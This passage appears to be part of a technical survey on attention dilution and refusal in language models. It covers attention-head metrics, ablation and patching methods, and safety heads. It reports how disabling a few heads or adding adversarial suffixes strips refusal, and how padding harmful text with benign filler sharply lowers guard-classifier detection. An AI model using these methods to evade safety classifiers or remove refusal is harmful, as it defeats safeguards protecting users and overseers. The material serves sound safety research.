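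Chen and colleagues use selectivity mainly to find heads that keep preferring the harmful span at every length. They argue that choosing heads this way automatically excludes those that put most of their weight on an attention sink, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a head puts 99% of its weight on the first token and divides the other 1% between the request and the filler with a gap of 4. Its selectivity is still 55, but it has almost no attention on the request to lose. The selection seems to have worked anyway, since the chosen heads still gave the harmful span between 3% and 15% of their weight on average at 32,768 words.

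### Attention ratio and attention rate

Zhao, Fu and colleagues compare two parts of the same prompt, a harmful instruction $H$ and the harmless puzzle $P$ that comes with it. For each head, the attention ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} a_i}{\sum_{i \in P} a_i}$$

They chose this measure because both spans stay the same however long the model reasons, so the composition of the prompt can't affect the comparison. Unfortunately, it also makes the ratio insensitive to dilution. The following step isn't in their paper, but it takes one line. Each weight is $e^{s_i}/Z$, so

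$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} e^{s_i} / Z}{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i} / Z} = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}}$$

The reasoning tokens appear only in $Z$, which cancels. The prompt comes before the reasoning, so causal masking keeps the prompt's keys the same however long the reasoning is. If the query also stays the same, and we ignore the effect of distance, the scores in the last expression don't change. Suppose a head gives the instruction 0.20 of its weight and the puzzle 0.40. If added text dilutes these to 0.10 and 0.20, the ratio is still 0.5.

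Yet the measured ratio fell from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. In a single head, this would mean that the instruction's tokens lost about 0.18 points of score relative to the puzzle's. Dilution alone can't cause that loss, so something else must have changed.

One possible cause of the lost attention is the query, which may match the puzzle better than the request after a long stretch of puzzle-solving. Dilution could still be indirectly responsible. If early heads bring less information about the request to the last token, the queries that later layers compute from that token's vector will also contain less information about the request.

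Position can also affect the measurement. Longer reasoning moves the last token away from both spans by the same number of tokens, but rotary encoding can change the two spans' attention scores by different amounts.

Averaging across heads can also lower the ratio, even if no head's own ratio changes. For example, one head might give the instruction a weight of 0.30 and the puzzle 0.10, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.45. Adding the two heads' weights before dividing gives a ratio of 0.35/0.55, or 0.64. If added text then shrinks both of the first head's weights tenfold and both of the second head's twofold, the combined ratio drops to 0.055/0.235, or 0.23, though the heads' own ratios are still 3 and 0.11. Averaging the heads' ratios instead of their weights avoids this. Zhao, Fu and colleagues define the ratio for a single head, and that definition doesn't show which method they used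 for their whole-model curve. Some of their single-head curves also decline, such as those for heads 8 and 13 in layer 30, and a changed query or position is the more likely cause of those declines.

The attention rate that Hu and colleagues use compares two runs instead of two spans:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{mass on the request with the added text}}{\text{mass on the request alone}}$$

Unlike the ratio, the rate registers dilution, because the two runs have different values of $Z$, which don't cancel. Each head serves as its own baseline, so heads with very different attention patterns can be compared. But the rate doesn't show the absolute size of the loss. A head that goes from 0.6 to 0.3 and one that goes from 0.0006 to 0.0003 both have a rate of 0.5.

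The rate also can't distinguish more competitors from stronger ones, as the attacks with a fixed 60 added tokens showed. Its meaning changes slightly when the added text comes before the request, because that text can alter the request's own keys. Hu and colleagues apply the rate to attacks of this kind, which place a series of example conversations before the request.

A single head whose scores never change shows how the four measures respond to pure dilution. Let the prompt consist of a 20-token request and a 40-token puzzle, with every token scoring 4 points above the distractor text:

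| Distractor tokens | Mass on the request | Selectivity | Attention ratio | Attention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | undefined | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 55 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 55 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 55 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Someone who looked only at selectivity or the attention ratio would conclude that nothing had happened to this head.

### Averages, words and tokens

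An average over all heads could in principle barely reflect a safety-critical loss in a few heads and mostly reflect a harmless loss in the others. In Chen and colleagues' six classifiers, the 5% of heads with the most attention on the harmful span held between 28% and 52% of the total attention on it at 256 words. If those heads had lost all of that attention and the others none, the average would have fallen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.1. The average seems to be a fair guide here, however, because the top 5% held a similar share (34% to 51%) at 32,768 words. The heads that attend most to the harmful span lost their attention at about the same pace as the rest.

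A smaller problem is that Chen and colleagues measure input length in words, but softmax runs over tokens. Ordinary English takes roughly 1.3 tokens per word, while a request full of chemical names might take 2. A 100-word request of that kind makes up 1% of a 10,000-word input by words and 1.5% by tokens. This difference is equivalent to only about 0.4 points of score gap, so it hardly matters within one kind of filler. It could matter more between kinds, because Chen and colleagues also tested code and Chinese text at the same nominal lengths, and inputs with equal word counts may contain quite different numbers of competing tokens.

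The request's share of the text also differs from its share of the attention. A 20-token request among 1,000 distractor tokens makes up 2% of the text, but a head with a gap of 4 gives the request 52% of its attention weight. Chen and colleagues show that classifiers miss more harmful content as its share of the words shrinks, but this would be true under any explanation in which surrounding text does damage, so their result doesn't measure attention.

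### Why weight is not influence

Even an accurate measurement of the attention weight doesn't establish that the model's decision depended on it. Jain and Wallace raised the general problem in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which studied text classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, with a single attention layer on top. They found that a word's attention weight agreed poorly with other measures of its importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted, although those measures agreed well with each other. Shuffling the weights, or replacing them with very different ones, often left the prediction almost unchanged.

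Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding and disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights by hand, separately for each input, so the weights no longer came from the model's learned parameters. They had not shown that a trained model could produce such weights. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention, so shuffling the weights could do little harm. On a set of news articles, a classifier that gave every word the same weight scored 0.960 on F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1), and one with learned weights scored 0.964.

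In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and combined its outputs using weights the network had not learned itself. On movie reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions while attending differently. The original model's weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation.

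Both sides argued mainly from experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out. In a transformer, the formula for a head's output already shows how weight and influence can come apart. Token $i$ contributes $a_i v_i W_O$ to the output, so a large weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds very little. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) addressed this by taking the size of the transformed vectors into account. The corrected measure is the length of the contribution,

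$$\lVert a_i\, v_i W_O \rVert$$

If a sink gets a weight of 0.5 and its transformed vector has length 0.2, its contribution has length 0.1. A request token with a weight of 0.05 and a transformed vector of length 4 makes a contribution of length 0.2, twice that of the sink.

But length says nothing about direction. A long vector at right angles to the refusal direction adds nothing to refusal at that point, and two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel out. For a study of refusal it is better to project each contribution onto the refusal direction $\hat r$:

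$$C = \sum_i a_i \,\big(v_i W_O \cdot \hat r\big)$$

Arditi and colleagues used this projection, which they call direct feature attribution, to pick the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B that contribute most to refusal. They ran 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimized to prevent refusal), and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the added tokens. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced the eight heads' contributions and drew their attention away from the instruction. The result comes from one small model and one adversarial suffix.

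We can also split the sum by source token and keep only the terms for the harmful span. If the request comes before all the distractor text, its value vectors can't change, so any fall in its part of the sum must come from the attention weights. For a classifier, we can replace $\hat r$ with the direction that separates the output "unsafe" from "safe". The calculation is otherwise the same, apart from a correction for the final normalization.

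### Contributions that arrive indirectly

Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction measures only what the head itself adds along that direction. It misses information from the head that a later component converts into refusal. Weng and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious omission. They studied 18 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and asked two questions about every attention and feed-forward block.

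To see what information a block adds, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the block's output. Averaged over layers, this worked better with attention outputs than with feed-forward outputs in all 36 models. To see what a block does to the decision, they converted the residual stream $x$ into logits before and after the block and calculated

$$\text{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{r \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_c(x)}$$

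where $z$ is the logit of each token in a list of refusing or complying words. The change in this score across a block is the refusal that the block writes. They then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones.

In all 18 assistant versions, the feed-forward blocks contributed more to refusal in total than the attention blocks did. In the six reasoning models with reasoning switched off, the median totals at the start of the answer were 13.94 for feed-forward blocks and −1.47 for attention, which is slightly against refusal. The attention total was low partly because the blocks' positive and negative contributions were of similar size and largely cancelled out, so individual heads could still push strongly toward refusal, as they do in Qwen 1.8B. If attention mostly delivers evidence that later feed-forward blocks turn into refusal, a dilution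 study that counts only direct contributions will underestimate how much losing attention weight reduces refusal.

Path patching is designed to trace such indirect routes. Patching means recording a component's output in one run of the model and inserting it into another run. In path patching, only chosen later components receive the inserted value, while everything else proceeds as before. To test dilution, a researcher could record a head's output at the decision token when the model reads the request alone, insert it into the run with the long input, and pass it only to the later feed-forward blocks. If the margin recovers, the head's lost output affected the margin through those blocks.

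In a similar experiment, Weng and colleagues altered the attention outputs in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal score. They then reset the feed-forward outputs in later layers to their original values, which removed much more of the shift than resetting the later attention outputs did. This is evidence that attention affects refusal through the feed-forward blocks. But they intervened on whole blocks, so the experiment doesn't identify which attention heads are involved.

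### Removing, blocking and amplifying

Other causal tests change a head or its attention directly. One is to remove a head, by setting its output to zero, to see whether the model needs it. Zhao, Fu and colleagues removed the heads whose attention ratio fell most as reasoning grew longer, and this weakened the refusal component more than removing the same number of random heads. They needed that comparison because removing any head does some damage. The result shows only that these heads support refusal. A head could be essential to refusal and lose attention in long inputs, but the loss could still be too small to change anything.

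Researchers can block attention to chosen tokens as causal masking does, by forcing the weights on those tokens to zero, and the softmax spreads their share over the rest. If a verdict on a short input flips when the decision token is blocked from attending to the harmful span, the verdict depended on that direct connection. If the verdict stays the same, another token may have passed on information about the request. Blocking every later token from attending to the span removes these indirect routes too.

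Researchers can also hide the distractor text. Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful span and the template, and as a control they kept an equal amount of random filler instead of the span. Recall rose with the harmful span visible and fell with the filler, so shortening the input isn't enough to restore detection. Hiding all the filler removes its competition for attention, but it also removes anything the filler itself contributed to the decision and any change it made to the vectors of later tokens. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery is due to attention.

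Amplification comes closest to isolating the weights. Chen and colleagues left the text as it was, multiplied the decision token's weights on the harmful span by $\alpha$ in selected heads, and rescaled all the weights to sum to 1. For a head with mass $A$ on the span, the new mass is

$$A' = \frac{\alpha A}{1 + (\alpha - 1)A}$$

With $\alpha = 8$, an attention mass of 0.01 becomes 0.07 and a mass of 0.20 becomes 0.67. Multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ is equivalent to adding $\ln \alpha$ to the span's scores, so $\alpha = 8$ widens the gap by 2.1 points. In a head without a sink, this exactly offsets an eightfold increase in distractor text. The researchers applied the same multipliers to random heads as a control. The method requires knowing where the harmful span is, so it can test an explanation but can't protect a deployed classifier.

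Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-set weights also applies here. The model didn't compute the amplified pattern and might never produce it, and later layers may react to it in unusual ways. A successful rescue also doesn't prove that lost attention caused the failure, because increasing attention to a request could trigger detection even if the model had missed it for some other reason.

Running the test in reverse would help with that. The same formula works with $\alpha$ below 1, so a researcher could take a short input that the classifier flags correctly and, without adding any text, lower the weight on the harmful span to the level measured in a long input. If the classifier then labeled the input "safe", the loss of attention would be enough to cause the failure. If it still flagged the input, the added text must also contribute to the failure in some other way.

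## Which heads read the harmful request

A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters has roughly a thousand attention heads, so researchers have to choose which ones to remove or amplify. For dilution, the heads that matter are those that read the harmful request and, by doing so, affect whether the model refuses. Most methods test only whether a head attends to the request or only whether refusal depends on that head.

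### Disabling heads one at a time

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disable one head and measure how far the model's output moves. Let $p(w)$ be the probability that the model's next token after a harmful query $q$ is $w$, and $p_{-h}(w)$ the same probability with head $h$ disabled. The head's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

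$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{p_{-h}(w)}$$

The score is zero if disabling the head changes nothing, and it grows as the distributions move apart. Chat models usually open their refusals in much the same way, so Zhou and colleagues take a large shift as a sign that the model is moving toward compliance. The score doesn't measure the direction of the shift, so they also let the model write 128 tokens and count the harmful answers.

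The researchers disable heads in two ways. One is to multiply the value matrix $W_V$ by a tiny number, which makes the head's output nearly vanish. The other is to multiply $W_Q$ or $W_K$ by a tiny number, which makes all the head's scores nearly equal, so the softmax gives each of the $i$ visible tokens a weight of about $1/i$. The head still writes to the residual stream, but its output is an unweighted average over those tokens.

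In Llama-2-7b-chat, flattening the single highest-scoring head for each query raised the share of harmful answers from 0.04 to 0.64, averaged over three sets of harmful queries. In Vicuna-7b it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. One head accounts for about 0.006% of the model's parameters.

To find heads that matter across many queries, Zhou and colleagues collect the final layer's vectors for a set of harmful queries and extract the main directions in which the vectors vary. A head scores high if disabling it rotates those directions by a large angle. Their greedy search, Sahara, disables the highest-scoring head, then repeatedly disables whichever remaining head adds most to the rotation. Flattening three heads in Llama-2 brought the share of harmful answers to 0.72. With larger groups the share fell because the model began to produce nonsense, which doesn't count as a harmful answer. Most of the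 1,024 heads made almost no difference when flattened alone.

### Projecting heads onto the refusal direction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score each head by what it writes, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They project its output at the last token, $O_h$, onto the refusal direction $r$, but ignore the sign:

$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

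In four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked the heads by this score for each of 50 harmful prompts, silenced the top $n$, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. Silencing even a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama-3 8B refused a request but gave detailed help with it after 50 of its heads were silenced. The top heads were also consistent across prompts. In Llama-2, two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 ranked near the top for every prompt.

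The absolute value in the formula is a weakness because heads that strongly suppress refusal score as high as heads that strongly promote it. Silencing the top heads could therefore remove some of each. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traced each head's contribution to refusal in reasoning models and found that a small fraction of heads strongly suppress it.

Silencing many heads also damages the model in other ways. With about 200 heads silenced, answers became very short or incoherent. The share of Qwen 7B's replies saying it wasn't sure what the user meant rose from 4% with 100 heads silenced to 46% with 200. Huang and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the model's safety has recovered.

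### Heads that prefer the harmful span at every length

Neither of these methods checks whether a head attends to the request. Chen and colleagues start from there. At each of their eight input lengths, they rank all $N$ heads of a classifier by selectivity, its per-token preference for the harmful span. They then average the ranks. If $r_L(h)$ is the rank of head $h$ at length $L$, its stability score is

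$$S(h) = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{L} \left(1 - \frac{r_L(h)}{N}\right)$$

A head that ranks first at every length scores just under 1, and one that always ranks in the middle scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues call the top 5% "guard-specialized retrieval heads". In their six classifiers, most of these heads are between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers.

The uneven spread of attention is better evidence that these heads are special than the list itself, since any ranking has a top 5%. A single head supplies between 0.8% and 2.8% of all attention on the harmful span, compared with about 0.1% if a thousand heads shared it equally. On short inputs, the top 5% of heads supply the 28% to 52% given earlier, and the top 10% supply 44% to 71%. These shares come from ranking heads by attention mass, whereas the stability score ranks them by selectivity, so the two lists may contain different heads.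 Amplifying attention in the heads chosen by stability also improves detection, which suggests that at least some of them affect the verdict.

### Safety heads or general retrieval heads

A head that picks out a harmful passage in an encyclopedia article might pick out any passage that doesn't belong there. Language models are known to have heads with a general talent for this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model a question that it could answer only by copying the sentence out. They counted a token as retrieved by a head if the head's largest weight fell on that token, inside the hidden sentence, at the moment the model wrote it. With $k$ for the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ for those the head retrieved,

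$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In every model they examined, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Masking the top 50 heads cut the models' scores on the copying test to below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered them much less. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same score to detect retrieval heads.

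The retrieval score requires a head to take part in copying, but a safety classifier only answers "unsafe", a word that may not occur in the input. A head could therefore be essential to the verdict and still have a retrieval score of zero. Chen and colleagues drop the copying condition and measure only a head's preference for the hidden text. Computing both scores in one classifier would show whether the two measures identify the same heads. Another test would be to hide a harmless sentence instead of a harmful one. If the same heads attend to it, they are general retrieval heads that the classifier also uses for safety. Chen and colleagues computed their attention measures only on unsafe samples, so their results don't distinguish a preference for harmful text from a preference for any text that stands out.

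They did test whether safety training created the heads. They ran each classifier and a general-purpose model from which it derives on the same inputs, and measured attention from the same position. The general-purpose models have no fixed words for "safe" and "unsafe", so only attention could be compared. At 32,768 words the results were:

| Classifier | Top 5% share, base model | Top 5% share, classifier | Rank correlation | Heads in both top 5% lists |
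|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 20.0% | 33.7% | 0.75 | 12 of 52 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 30.6% | 44.5% | 0.96 | 33 of 52 |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 31.3% | 51.2% | 0.88 | 33 of 52 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 27.9% | 42.9% | 0.88 | 21 of 40 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 30.9% | 38.8% | 0.82 | 33 of 58 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 25.9% | 38.9% | 0.79 | 10 of 58 |

The share of all attention on the harmful span that came from each model's own top 5% of heads was 8 to 20 percentage points higher in the classifiers than in the base models. At 256 words the difference was much smaller, between −0.3 and 8.4 points. As the input grew, this share fell in most of the base models but held steady or rose in most of the classifiers.

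The rank correlation compares the order of all the heads by attention on the harmful span. It was at least 0.74 in every pair, and Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training strengthened heads that already existed instead of moving the job to new ones. That holds for the ranking as a whole. The last column is less tidy. Chen and colleagues give the overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number on either list, which comes to between 0.09 and 0.47, and the counts in the table follow from those figures. Two random lists of this size would share about three heads. So the overlap is well above chance everywhere, but in LlamaGuard3 and YuFeng-XGuard most of the classifier's top heads were not among the base model's top heads. A correlation over a thousand heads can be high because the hundreds of heads that ignore the request keep their places. In these two classifiers, training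 seems to have promoted many heads that previously paid the request only moderate attention. (For LlamaGuard3, part of the change may have another source. The comparison model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but Chen and colleagues list the plain version as its backbone.)

The strengthening was large. At 32,768 words, attention on the harmful span from each model's own top 5% of heads averaged between 1.7% and 5.7% in the base models and was 1.8 to 5.3 times as high in the classifiers. Dilution still occurred, and in five of the six pairs the classifier's heads lost attention faster than the base model's as the input grew, presumably because they had more attention on the span to begin with.

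Wu and colleagues found the same continuity in general retrieval heads. Retrieval scores in a base model and in versions trained further for chat or long inputs correlated above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated model families. Zhou and colleagues replaced only the attention parameters of an aligned chat model with those of its base model, and the hybrid was nearly as safe as the aligned model. Pretraining evidently supplies most of the attention that refusal needs, at least on the short prompts they used. The classifiers differed most from their base models on long inputs, which this experiment didn't cover.

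### Recognizing harm and carrying out the refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the same division among heads. They used path patching to find heads that influence whether a particular jailbreak succeeds, then set each head's output to zero. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak succeeded more often without it.

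They then asked what these heads do. They appended a question to each instruction that reversed the usual replies, so that the model should answer with an acceptance if the instruction was harmful and a refusal if it was harmless. A model that recognizes harm can pass this test without refusing anything. Deng and colleagues multiplied the safety heads' outputs by a factor $w$ and counted how many instructions the model identified as harmful:

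| Model and instructions | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=3$ | $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, harmful | 51.5% | 89.0% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmless | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | 97.1% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama-2 recognized far fewer harmful instructions without its safety heads, so these heads help it detect harm. Qwen2.5 recognized just as many without its safety heads, but its performance collapsed when Deng and colleagues amplified them. This makes sense if the heads drive refusal, because the model refused harmful instructions in a test where refusing meant "harmless".

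This contrast comes from only two models and one kind of jailbreak, and multiplying a head's output by five takes it far outside its normal range. The result with the heads removed is more convincing than the collapse under amplification, because it depends on a less extreme change to the model.

The distinction matters for dilution because the two kinds of head may read different tokens. A head that recognizes harm has to get information from the request, but a head that carries out refusal could read a judgment that earlier heads have already stored at a template token. Added text might then draw most of this head's attention away from the request without impairing it, as long as it still reads the template token. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes heads that support refusal and, on harmful inputs, focus on the empty reasoning section that a model produces when its reasoning mode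 is off. Removing these heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did.

It may also explain why studies place the important heads at such different depths:

| Study | What earns a head a high score | Where the top heads sit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Disabling it changes the output or the final layer's vectors | Mainly early; the top head in Llama-2 is in layer 2 of 32 |
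| *When Thinking Backfires* | It attends to the empty reasoning section | Lower layers |
| Chen and colleagues | It prefers the harmful span at every length | 40–70% of depth |
| Huang and colleagues | Its output lies along the refusal direction | Middle to upper layers |
| Deng and colleagues | Swapping its output changes the model's reply | In Llama-2, layers 15–17 and 25–27 of 32 |

Later layers build on an early head's output, so disabling that head can have a large effect even if it writes nothing along the refusal direction. A projection onto that direction counts only direct contributions, so it favors heads in later layers. The location of the top heads also varies by model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) applied one scoring method to three model families and found the top heads in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, but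 between 12% and 60% of the way through the layers in Gemma.

A dilution study would do best to focus on early and middle layers, where heads are more likely to be collecting information from the request. Results from Zhao, Fu and colleagues fit this. They removed heads that attend less to the request during long reasoning, and found that removing the earlier ones weakened refusal more than removing the later ones.

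### Is refusal concentrated in a few heads?

Researchers disagree about how far refusal depends on any small set of heads. Flattening a single head in Llama-2 suggests that it depends on very few. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found the opposite in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where zeroing each of the 336 heads in turn never reduced refusal. Zeroing all the attention in layer 12 also left refusal intact, and zeroing layer 0 broke the model. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, only removing the first layer clearly reduced refusal. Refusals fell from 100% to 69%, but the share of coherent answers fell too, so the model may have been malfunctioning. The Phi-3-medium test used only 16 prompts.

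Part of the disagreement comes from how the heads are disabled. The null results come from zeroing heads, and the strongest positive result comes from flattening one. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads for a whole set of queries in Llama-2, flattening one to five heads raised the share of harmful answers by 0.58 to 0.72, while shrinking the heads' output changed it by between −0.01 and +0.03. They conclude that safety depends on heads extracting the right information from the input. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also pick out almost entirely different heads. But when they chose heads separately for each query, shrinking the output did raise the share, by 0.22 to 0.30 on average.

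The number of heads removed also matters. Huang and colleagues got harmful answers after zeroing heads, but they zeroed dozens at once and chose a new set for each prompt. If several heads carry the same information, removing one has no effect because the others still supply it, so a test that removes one head at a time can't distinguish a head that does nothing from one that has a substitute. Wu and colleagues found this kind of backup in retrieval. When they masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the weaker ones still recovered part of the hidden sentence, and the model began to invent answers only when they masked more.

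Training also affects how concentrated refusal is in a few heads. Huang and colleagues trained their four models further on refusals while randomly switching off half of the heads at each step, which forces the model to spread refusal across more heads. The rate of harmful answers then rose much more slowly as heads were removed. Four automated attacks had produced harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time before this training. Afterward, they did so 2% of the time or less in three models and 1% to 21% of the time in the fourth. The reported results compare these models with the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal training rather than from switching off heads.

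*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports that zeroing up to 20 heads, chosen for their attention to the system prompt instead of the request, flipped at most one refusal in each of three models. It also reports that changing where heads attend had a large effect in two of the three.

### Why removing a head does not imitate dilution

Ablating a head by zeroing its output can overestimate or underestimate the damage from dilution, because a diluted head still produces output, most of which now comes from the distractor text. In the earlier example, a head pushes toward refusal by 10 units at full strength, and its attention mass on the request falls to 0.10. If the distractor text pushes neither way, the head still contributes 1.0, so removing it does more damage than diluting it. If the distractor text pushes 3 units against refusal, the head's total is −1.7, and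 dilution does more damage.

Redundancy protects a model against losing a few heads, but much less against a loss that affects every head reading the request. If ten heads each contribute 1 unit toward refusal and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 5, removing any four heads leaves 6. The model still refuses, so no small group of heads looks necessary. But added text can lower all ten heads' attention to the request at once. If each head loses 60% of its contribution, the total falls to 4 and the model complies.

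Flattening is more like dilution in that it changes the attention weights and leaves the head running, but it changes the weights differently. It sets the score gap in the softmax formula to zero, whereas dilution in the strict sense keeps the gap and adds competing tokens. On a short prompt, the two have quite different effects. If a 20-token request makes up half of a 40-token prompt, a flattened head still gives the request half of its weight, but it can no longer favor the few words that make the request harmful. Dilution leaves that ability intact.

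Flattening can also increase the output of a nearly inactive head. A head that normally keeps 95% of its weight on an attention sink adds little to the residual stream, but once flattened it adds an average of the whole prompt. This interference could cause some of the effect in Llama-2. But flattening the safety heads hardly changed the model's scores on five general tests, so any interference would have to affect refusal much more than other abilities.

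So the null results from zeroing don't count against the dilution hypothesis, nor do the successes confirm it. Reversing the amplification test, with a multiplier below 1, would imitate dilution more closely if it covered every head that reads the request.

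## Evidence from safety classifiers

Safety classifiers test the dilution claim most directly, because their decision can be read from a single number, the margin between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues surrounded harmful text with increasing amounts of filler, used the margin to trace the resulting errors to the attention weights, and then changed the attention to see whether detection recovered.

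### Building the test inputs

The labeled samples came from 17 public safety benchmarks and included safe and unsafe examples of both prompts and model responses. Chen and colleagues placed each sample in text from English Wikipedia, at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The finished inputs came in eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words.

Encyclopedia articles can describe violence and crime, which would make the labels wrong, so the researchers ran several classifiers over every chunk of filler and removed any that a classifier flagged. They made two versions of each input, one with random chunks and one with the chunks most similar in meaning to the sample. This produced 30,400 inputs, 17,600 of them with an unsafe sample.

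The control set, with copies of an unsafe sample in place of the filler, had 8,800 inputs.

The researchers tested 13 classifiers. Two of these can also output "controversial", and they scored both twice, under a strict and a loose reading of that label, which makes 15 settings.

### Unsafe recall falls by half

Unsafe recall is the percentage of unsafe samples that a classifier labels unsafe. It was lower at 32,768 words than at 256 in all 15 settings, by 50.1 points on average. Safe recall, the percentage of safe samples labeled safe, hardly changed. The individual settings average to a rise of 1.3 points, although the study's text reports a fall of 1.3. The table shows the most and least affected classifiers, followed by the six whose attention Chen and colleagues analyzed.

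| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 → 32,768 words | Unreadable outputs, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8 → 56.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1 → 79.9% | 6.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1 → 98.3% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 92.1 → 85.0% | 7.5% |
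| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78.1% | 36.9% | 16.9% | 86.3 → 54.1% | 36.0% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2 → 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8 → 95.3% | 0.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 32.4% | 89.4 → 94.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points. It isn't one of the six models, so the study can't show whether its attention heads kept their weight on the harmful text or it gave the right verdict without their doing so.

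Some of the losses occurred because classifiers failed to give a verdict. A classifier has to answer in a fixed format, and at the longest length four of them often produced output that the researchers' software couldn't read. Each such output counts as an error, which lowers both kinds of recall. Safe recall fell only for these four classifiers. In the other 11 settings, it rose by 7.9 points on average.

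WildGuard's 86-point drop therefore combines two failures, and possibly a third. WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B, whose context window of about 32,000 tokens is too short for 32,768 English words. But WildGuard's recall had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words, well inside the window.

For safety classifiers, the kind of added text can matter more than the amount. When Chen and colleagues gave YuFeng-XGuard prompts that opened with a long series of harmful example conversations, 88.1% of its outputs were unreadable. They attribute this to the examples taking over the output.

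*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports a similar loss in chat models. The researchers gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. When they added harmless sentences without changing the number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models still named about the right proportion of sentences, so they seem to have judged roughly how much harmful text there was but not which sentences contained it.

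### Does the filler just push verdicts toward "safe"?

If unsafe recall falls while safe recall rises, the classifier is labeling more inputs safe. This may be because it no longer detects the evidence of harm, or because harmless text makes the whole input look harmless.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, favor something closer to the second explanation. They gave 6,795 harmful queries to three Llama Guard models and two general models prompted to act as classifiers. Adding five retrieved Wikipedia passages to a query changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. On 1,569 harmless queries, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. In both cases the passages mostly moved verdicts toward "safe".

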